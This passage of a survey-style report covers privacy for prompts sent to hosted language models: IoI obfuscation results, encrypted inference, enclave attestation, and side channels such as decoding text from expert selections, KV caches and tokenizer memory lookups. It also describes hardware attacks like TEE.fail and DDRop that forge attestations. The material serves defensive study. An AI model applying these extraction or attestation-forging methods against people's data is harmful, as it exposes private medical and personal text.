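1. The client collects ordinary sentences that the model classifies with high confidence. They can come from any source, and the model's verdict on them doesn't have to be correct.
2. The client attaches one of these obfuscators to the real text. It applies an input disguise to the combination and, separately, to the obfuscator alone.
3. It sends both to the provider, shuffled together with the requests for other texts.
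4. It compares the two sets of scores to see which way the real text pushed the verdict.

In the paper's example, the model answers a question about an illness with "yes" or "no". The obfuscator alone scores 0.12 for "yes", and the obfuscator combined with the real text scores 0.35. The provider sees "no" both times, but the client subtracts the first score from the second, finds that the real text raised the score for "yes" by 0.23, and concludes that the true verdict is "yes". The client needs the scores to do this, so IoI would not work with a service that returned only the winning class.

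A single obfuscator is unreliable. If it already scores 0.99 for "yes" on its own, a real text that also means "yes" can hardly raise the score any further. The client therefore uses a balanced group, with one obfuscator for each class, and adds up the changes. If s_i is the model's score for class i, and b_j is the obfuscator for class j, the client picks the class i with the highest value of

Σ_j [s_i(b_j with x) − s_i(b_j)]

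In a test with five classes, accuracy rose by more than 15% when the client used five randomly chosen obfuscators instead of one. Balanced groups raised accuracy further, and their results varied less.

### Results on four datasets

Yao and colleagues tested IoI on four standard datasets. The task in SST-2 is to classify a film review as positive or negative, and SST-5 uses a five-step scale for the same task. The task in MRPC is to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QNLI it is to determine whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The table shows how often the verdicts were correct.

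| Dataset | No protection | Recovered by the client | Visible to the provider | Blind guess | Requests per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.3% | 77.0% | 50% | 4 |
| SST-5 | 50.0% | 46.7% | 33.9% | 20% | 10 |
| MRPC | 86.0% | 74.5% | 57.0% | 50% | 4 |
| QNLI | 91.5% | 84.9% | 64.8% | 50% | 4 |

On SST-2 the client lost only about one percentage point, but a provider that believed the visible verdicts would have been right 77% of the time. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect about 75% when a scheme blends two examples. Half the time both examples belong to the same class, and the verdict is right. Otherwise, it is right about half the time. On MRPC the provider would have been much closer to blind guessing, but the client lost 11.5 points.

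The client can hide the verdict better by repeating the obfuscator so that it outweighs the real text. With ten copies, the verdicts visible to the host on SST-2 were right only about 55% of the time, but the client's accuracy also fell to about 82%.

The client sends two requests per class, one with an obfuscator alone and one with the same obfuscator and the real text. A client with many texts can reuse the obfuscators' scores, which reduces the number of requests for each text towards one per class. A service that chose among 50 diseases would still need at least 50 requests per patient.

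### What the provider could undo

The results in the table come from tests without any input disguise. The provider could therefore have read the real text inside each combination and classified it separately, so IoI's protection depends on the disguise used with it. When Yao and colleagues added PP-BERT's noise at a moderate level, the client recovered 90.8% of the SST-2 verdicts correctly, and 75.9% of the verdicts visible to the provider were right. At the strongest level, the visible verdicts were no better than chance, but the client's accuracy was only 53%. PP-BERT also produces lists of numbers instead of text, so it wouldn't work with an ordinary text API, although the paper describes its setting as a black box.

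The privacy argument assumes that nobody can invert the disguise and that the same text looks different each time it is disguised. Shuffled activations seemed just as safe until Thomas and colleagues inverted them. *DeepInvert* (2026) studies a provider that learns to invert disguised embeddings by disguising its own texts, which don't have to resemble the client's.

Yao and colleagues also argue that the provider can't work out which requests belong together. With three classes, one text produces six requests, and there are more than a billion ways to choose six requests out of 100. With two classes, one text produces four requests, and there are only 3.9 million ways to choose them, which a computer can go through quickly. These counts also assume that the provider has no clues, but the obfuscators in the SST-2 test all scored above 0.99 on their own, so a less certain verdict probably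 came from a combination.

Something similar went wrong with InstaHide, a method that hid private training images by blending each with several others and randomly flipping the signs of the pixel values. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize which blends shared a source image, then grouped the blends and reconstructed nearly identical copies of all 100 private images in a public challenge. *InstaHide* (2020), by Huang, Song, Li and Arora, had warned that a related method for hiding images at prediction time might be open to attack. The result doesn't carry over directly to IoI, because each image in the challenge appeared in 50 blends, while a text in the IoI tests appeared in two to five, with a fresh disguise each time.

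### Totals survive the shuffling

To estimate how common a disease is, the provider doesn't need to match any requests. Suppose there are two classes and the visible verdict on a combination is right 77% of the time for both. If 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease, the share of combinations with a positive verdict is

0.10 × 0.77 + 0.90 × 0.23 = 28.4%

If half of the patients have it, the share is 50%. The obfuscators sent alone split evenly between the classes, so they shrink the difference without removing it. Across all requests, the provider would see 39% positive verdicts in the first case and 50% in the second. With a thousand patients, this gap is far larger than chance would produce. The provider can find the 77% by trying the scheme on its own texts, then calculate the true share of patients who have it. Ten copies of the obfuscator would shrink the gap to about two percentage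 points, but would reduce accuracy as described above.

Yao and colleagues offer the even totals in their tests as evidence of privacy. On SST-2, 46.5% of all visible verdicts were negative and 53.5% positive, but an unprotected classifier would also have produced nearly even totals, because the dataset contains about as many positive reviews as negative ones. MRPC is a better test, because about two-thirds of its sentence pairs match. The visible totals there were 51% and 49%, so IoI did hide the imbalance, though this was also the dataset where it reduced the client's accuracy the most.

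### Verdicts that only the client can decrypt

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is encrypted too, and only the client has the key. The provider therefore cannot see the verdicts to count them, and it cannot read a message hidden in a score unless the client passes the score on.

*Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval* (Kaur, Cachet and colleagues, 2026) describes such a classifier for health misinformation. The client's computer turns a text into 1,324 numbers and encrypts them. The server multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the client decrypts the total and converts it into a verdict. The classifier was right for 97.1% of 1,081 test items, with or without encryption. Calling every item genuine would have been right for 83%. Encryption,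 scoring and decryption took about 0.12 seconds, and the two sides exchanged 2.1 megabytes. The process is this fast because the client runs the language models itself and the server does only the last, simplest step.

Running the whole model on encrypted text protects the verdict far better than IoI, but it is much slower than IoI's few ordinary requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a system called MOAI to run all twelve layers of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on encrypted texts. The encrypted model scored 93.8% on SST-2 and 90.5% on QNLI, within 0.2 points of the same model without encryption, and the two versions gave different verdicts for only 4 of 1,822 SST-2 texts. On one graphics card, MOAI takes about ten hours to process a batch of 256 texts, an average of 2.36 minutes per text. That might suit a hospital sorting its archive, but not a patient waiting for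 an answer.

### Answers longer than a verdict

IoI was designed for classification. Yao and colleagues explain that in a written answer, words about the real text would mix with words about the obfuscator, and the answer's length would vary. The clinic's question about metoclopramide needs a written answer.

Yao, Shi and colleagues (2026), a different team, nevertheless tested IoI on open-ended medical and legal questions in *Beyond Local vs. External*. With GPT-4o mini as the outside model, IoI's legal answers scored lower on four of five quality measures than those of a small model on the client's computer. In the other three settings, IoI mostly scored slightly higher than the local model.

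The paper's own method, GTKA, sends the provider several general questions and has a local model assemble the final answer, which the provider never sees. The clinic might ask how common nausea drugs work and which kinds of drugs can worsen movement disorders. On the same legal questions, an attacker choosing from a list of candidates identified the true source 22.6% of the time with GTKA and 24.0% with IoI, a small gain in privacy.

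Another approach is to use a secret code for the vocabulary. In AloePri, a system from ByteDance, Lin and colleagues have the client shuffle the token numbers and transform the model's weights to match. The provider runs the transformed model on coded prompts and returns coded answers. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy by at most 3.5%, and the attacks they tested recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. The client needs the weights, which rules out closed models. The code also stays the same between requests, so a provider can count how often each coded token appears and compare the counts with ordinary language, which could help break the code. Lin and colleagues include this kind of attack in their threat model.

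*AlienLM* (2026) also uses a secret vocabulary but doesn't need access to the model's weights. The client uses the provider's fine-tuning service to train a closed model on the coded language, and has to trust the provider to run the training and the requests correctly.

*SharedRequest* (2026) lets the provider read the prompts and answers but hides who sent them. An intermediary mixes the queries of many users with decoys, discards the answers to the decoys, and forwards the rest in a masked form that it can't read. This doesn't help if the text of a question identifies the patient. Huang and colleagues instead hide both the prompt and the generated answer from the cloud by handling them in protected hardware that the client controls.

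## Secure enclaves: what the host can still observe

Computing on encrypted text is still too slow for long answers. An enclave avoids this problem by letting the provider's machine decrypt the clinic's question and run the ordinary model on the readable text. The enclave is a protected area of the hardware that the *host*, whoever operates the machine, is not supposed to be able to read.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six kinds of enclave. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The *hypervisor*, the program that manages virtual machines, can normally read their memory, but TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt that memory and block the hypervisor's access. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics card, where most of a large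 model's calculations run.

### Checking the machine before sending anything

The clinic can't see the provider's hardware, so it needs evidence that the enclave exists and runs the right software. *Remote attestation* provides this evidence. Xie and colleagues describe the usual steps:

1. The processor computes a *measurement*, a short fingerprint of the exact software loaded into the enclave.
2. It puts the measurement in a document and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The document also contains the enclave's encryption key and a fresh random number from the client, so the host can't reuse an old one.
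3. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
4. If they match, the client encrypts its prompt with a key that only this enclave holds.

When a user's computer is too small to run the language model in sol pbc's journal app, the app can send work to a copy of the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. jer and extro (2026) explain in *confidential processing* that the app first verifies Nvidia's evidence for the graphics card and AMD's signature on the processor's report, which records the software the machine started with. The app also refuses processors with outdated firmware, and it sends nothing if any check fails. The values the app checks against are part of its open-source code, so the company can't change what the app accepts without publishing a new version.

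### What the client still has to trust

Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. An enclave could run a program that copies every prompt to the provider, and its attestation would still be valid. Someone therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that its measurement matches the attested one.

Enclave code is easier to audit if the program is small. In the enclave that Xie and colleagues designed for API routers, the part that handles the text has 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds per request. In a small trial, they planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to audit it. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. The software that runs a large language model is far longer, so it would be harder to audit. The router enclave hides the prompt only from the router's operator, and the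 model company still receives it in readable form.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes failures at companies that already sell enclave services. One of them, Phala, was apparently among the providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos canary test. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. At another company, NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but in November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code through two flaws in the open-source program that served the model inside the enclave. Attestation did not help, because the flawed program was the one NEAR AI had meant to run. Volunteer auditors had reported in August that some of the program's controls required no password, but they missed the flaws that the attacker used.

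At Venice, which resells such services, the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it each time. An insider could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed this. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 audit of a component that Phala and NEAR AI share.

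Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client can verify a genuine enclave and then unknowingly encrypt its data to a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp messages for AI features, was among the affected systems.

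Finally, the client has to trust the companies that make the chips, since their signatures are the basis for all the other checks.

Even when an enclave works perfectly, the host can still see some information. Xie and colleagues list what the host of their router can observe, including the length and timing of the request and answer, and the number of tokens. From this, the host might tell a short question about a drug from a long patient record, but it couldn't read either.

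### Speed and availability

Enclaves slow a model down only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters inside Intel enclaves and compared the results with tests on an Nvidia H100.

| Hardware | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
| Intel TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
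| Intel TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| Nvidia H100 graphics card | 4–8% |

The slowdown on the H100 shrank when the chip processed longer texts or more requests at once. By comparison, homomorphic encryption can make a calculation up to 10,000 times slower.

An enclave slows two processors more than one because the hardware has to encrypt everything they send to each other and the enclave software managed their memory poorly. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors and took longer than the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per word, which is roughly reading speed. The strongest current models are larger and run on many graphics cards, so these figures may understate how much they slow down.

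*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft, Meta and Google among the companies that already use enclaves, and gives WhatsApp's message summaries as an example. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere added enclaves to Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer its own copy of a model. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the models so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

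OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of customers on November 25, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted in attested hardware while the model processes them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) compares the service with Anthropic's plan, announced in September, to let businesses keep their data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. That plan controls who can read stored data, whereas Private Inference is meant to protect data while the model is running.

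OpenAI offers a separate system, Private Safety Processing, to detect misuse without showing its staff any prompts. Software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests and sends OpenAI only a limited signal, such as the type of activity.

### Choosing experts

An enclave hides the contents of a calculation, but some of its steps may still be visible from outside. A *side channel* leaks information through the way a computer works rather than through the data it sends. Many current language models have a step that reveals a surprising amount about the text they process.

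These are *mixture-of-experts* models. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router (unrelated to the API routers that resell access to models) sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many weights but use only some of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 24 layers and 32 experts per layer. For each token, the router picks four experts in every layer. For the word "disease", it might pick experts 3, 8, 17 and 30 in the first layer and a different four in the second. The router makes each choice from the token's activation, so the choices depend on the token and the text before it, even though a complete record of them contains no words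 or activations.

A rough calculation shows whether such a record has enough room to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so a record of 24 layers holds at most

24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

per token. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and naming one of them takes

log₂(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits

A single layer's choice, with at most 15.1 bits, is not enough to tell all the tokens apart, but two layers could be.

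The ceiling of 363 bits is much too high because it assumes that all combinations are equally common and that each layer's selection is independent of the others. Nuriyev and Kulp lowered it to 206 bits using the frequencies they measured. That is still too high because it ignores the overlap between layers, and much of the remaining information describes the context instead of the token. The calculation therefore shows only that the selections could identify the tokens, and an experiment was needed to find out whether they do.

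### From selections back to words

Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, split into 32-token pieces, and recorded which experts the model selected for each token. They then trained two kinds of decoder to turn these selections back into text and tested them on another 10 million tokens. The first decoded each token from its own selections, while the second used the selections for all 32 tokens together.

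| Decoder | First guess correct | Correct token in top 5 | Correct token in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| Whole sequence | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

The second decoder gets about 29 of 32 tokens right, so a reader would usually understand the passage. It does better because neighbouring words help it identify uncertain tokens. For example, "Parkinson's" makes "disease" a likely next word. Common words make up most of any text, so the average is a poor guide to how well the decoder would recover a rare word like "metoclopramide".

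The study's most important limitation is that Nuriyev and Kulp ran the model themselves, without an enclave, and recorded its selections directly. The 91.2% is therefore the accuracy of the decoding step, not the success rate of an attack on a protected service. An attacker would first have to obtain the selections, and the record might be incomplete or partly wrong. When the researchers replaced some of the selections with random ones, accuracy fell, but the decoder still recovered some of the text.

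Ding and colleagues showed in 2025 that a mixture-of-experts model's choice of experts can leak from the hardware it runs on. These choices are easier to get when several companies each run part of a model, because a company may need to know them to do its share of the work. They could also end up in performance logs that nobody thinks of as private.

The decoder also needs training data from the same kind of model. The researchers did not test whether it works on other models, and their main results use the selections from all 24 layers. They have not systematically studied texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the result is more relevant to the clinic's short question than to a full patient record.

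The researchers mainly advise protecting expert selections as carefully as the text and keeping them out of logs. To make the selections harder to observe, they also suggest giving all the experts similar amounts of work, adding dummy calculations or adding slight randomness to the routing. These changes could slow the model down or make its answers worse, but nobody has measured the size of these effects for this attack.

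### A cache outside the enclave

According to Luo and colleagues, an enclave service can leak its KV cache because fast services deliberately keep the cache in ordinary memory outside the enclave. The provider can then read the keys and values for every token of the prompt without breaking into the enclave.

In 2025, Luo and colleagues demonstrated three ways to recover text from the keys and values a model computes for each token. The most direct method reverses this computation. The model multiplies the list of numbers representing a token by known matrices, and in older models such as LLaMA-7B an attacker can undo the multiplication. In the first layer, the recovered list identifies the token. Newer models make the keys and values shorter than the original list, so many different lists could have produced the same key and value.

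The second method also works on newer models and at any layer. It is the token-by-token search that Thomas and colleagues used on activations, except that the attacker matches keys and values instead.

In the third method, the attacker loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds an instruction to repeat the preceding text. The model processes the cache as the earlier part of the conversation, so it may write out the prompt.

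The researchers' defence, KV-Cloak, multiplies the cache by secret matrices and shuffles each block in a new random order. The service can reverse this exactly, so the model's answers barely change, and the extra delay was mostly below 1%. An older scheme, KV-Shield, always used the same order, which made it vulnerable to statistical analysis. All three attacks produced only noise against KV-Cloak, but the researchers had designed those attacks themselves.

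### Looking up the words

The text can leak even before the model starts. A program called a *tokenizer*, which usually runs on the server's main processor, splits the prompt into tokens by looking up characters and pairs of characters in large tables. The enclave encrypts the tables, but the host can still see which parts of memory the tokenizer reads, and this pattern can reveal the text.

This is enough to recover the text, because the tokenizer makes the same series of lookups every time it processes the letters of "Parkinson's". Somebody who knows where each entry is stored can follow the lookups and reconstruct the word. Lee and colleagues report that an earlier attack, TDXRay, did this on Intel TDX with several families of models. The reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals. Unlike the study of expert selections, TDXRay was a complete attack on a working enclave,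 carried out while all its memory stayed encrypted.

The standard remedy is *oblivious RAM*, which rearranges data and adds dummy reads so that the host can't learn anything about the text from the pattern of lookups. It has been too slow for this purpose, with simple versions making the tokenizer 53 to 369 times slower. A better version made it about 19 times slower, so users waited on average three times as long for the first word of an answer.

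OTRO, a system designed by Lee and colleagues, relies on the tables staying unchanged while the service is running. It keeps several copies, each shuffled differently, and reshuffles one in the background while others are used for lookups. It also splits long prompts so that the graphics card can begin on the first part while the tokenizer works on the next. On prompts of realistic length, all but the smallest of the four models tested produced the first word as quickly as without protection. The host can still see how long the prompt is, though a service can make this less precise by grouping requests of similar length.

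### Enclosing only part of the model

Giving every client an enclave with its own complete copy of a large model would take an enormous amount of memory. Talaria (Huang et al., March 2026) therefore uses an enclave that the client controls only for the steps that don't need the model's weights, and keeps the KV cache there too. The provider's ordinary GPUs do the multiplications that use the weights, which make up most of the model.

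The graphics cards would normally receive the raw activations, so the enclave first adds a random mask to them. Suppose an entry of an activation is 7, the mask is 5 and the weight is 3. The graphics card receives 12 and returns 36. The enclave subtracts 5 × 3 = 15 and gets 21, which is 7 × 3.

But the enclave isn't allowed to know the weight, so it can't calculate 5 × 3 itself. Talaria solves this with some advance work. Let E be the activations, W the weights and M the mask. The enclave creates a public table B and asks the provider for BW. For each new token of the answer, it then picks a fresh secret table P and uses the mask M = PB. The provider returns

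(E + M)W = EW + MW

and the enclave can remove the second part without knowing W, because

MW = P(BW)

In the tests, Talaria cut the share of tokens recovered by existing attacks from more than 97.5% to an average of 1.34%. It did not change the model's answers.

The proof of privacy is less convincing than the tests, because it assumes that every entry of the mask is independently random. Talaria's masks are all combinations of the rows of B, which the provider knows. B has fewer rows than an activation has entries, so the masks can't be random in every direction. Huang and colleagues can't just add more rows, because with enough of them the enclave could calculate the provider's weights.

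They also exclude side channels and physical attacks, so their analysis doesn't cover leaks like the one TDXRay used. The enclave has to turn the prompt into tokens, and that step could leak the prompt in the same way.

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the work between an Intel TDX enclave and an unprotected graphics card in the same machine, but uses a different kind of mask. Without any mask, the researchers could reconstruct prompts from the data on the graphics card with almost 80% accuracy.

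An older system, Slalom, hides such data with completely random masks, but it has to convert the model's numbers to whole numbers, which makes the answers less accurate. SpliTEE instead adds differentially private noise. The enclave removes the effect of the noise after each calculation, so it doesn't build up in the answer as it would if a client sent a noisy prompt.

The noise can't be arbitrarily large, because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps seven digits, 1.234567 plus 100,000 becomes 100,001.2, and subtracting 100,000 leaves only 1.2. Batan Arachchige and colleagues calculated how large these rounding errors can get and chose a level of noise that doesn't affect the answers. They then trained an attack on data with the same kind of noise, and it recovered no more of a prompt than an unrelated prompt would have revealed. This is a stronger test than an attack trained without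 the noise.

SpliTEE ran two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, almost twice as fast as running everything in a CPU-only TDX enclave. A protected GPU such as the H100 loses only 4% to 8% of its speed, so SpliTEE is mainly useful on machines without one.

### Attacks on the hardware

All these designs depend on the enclave hardware, which researchers have repeatedly broken. In October 2025 a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including the keys that sign attestations. It uses a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attack takes about three minutes and that the attacker must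 also control the server's operating system.

Stolen signing keys are worse than a leak from one server because an attacker can use them to make an unprotected machine pass the client's checks. The researchers showed that this also works for Nvidia's protected graphics cards. The clinic's software would complete the attestation correctly and still send its question to a machine whose operator can read it.

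Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. SC Media reports that neither company intends to release a fix. Their position is reasonable if the threat is a hacker on the internet or another customer of the same cloud, but much less reassuring if it is the company that owns the server, because its staff can open the machine and already control the operating system. An enclave therefore protects the clinic better from a model company that runs on rented servers than from the operator of the data center.

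DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, instead exploits a gap in these enclaves' encryption, which keeps memory secret but doesn't prove that it is up to date. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a device that discards some changes to memory, so the enclave continues with old data without detecting the problem. They used it to forge attestations on Intel TDX. The attacker needs both the device and control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

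Other recent attacks need no device. A malicious hypervisor can use the attack in *Mior* (2026) to read and change the memory of machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP, or to forge their attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack that recovers data from such machines, and AMD has registered the flaw as CVE-2026-40671. A dishonest cloud company could run attacks like these on many servers without sending anyone into the data center. Manufacturers can sometimes fix such flaws with new firmware, and a client can then refuse machines that lack the update, as the journal app does. Until a fix exists, a vulnerable machine can pass all the client's checks.
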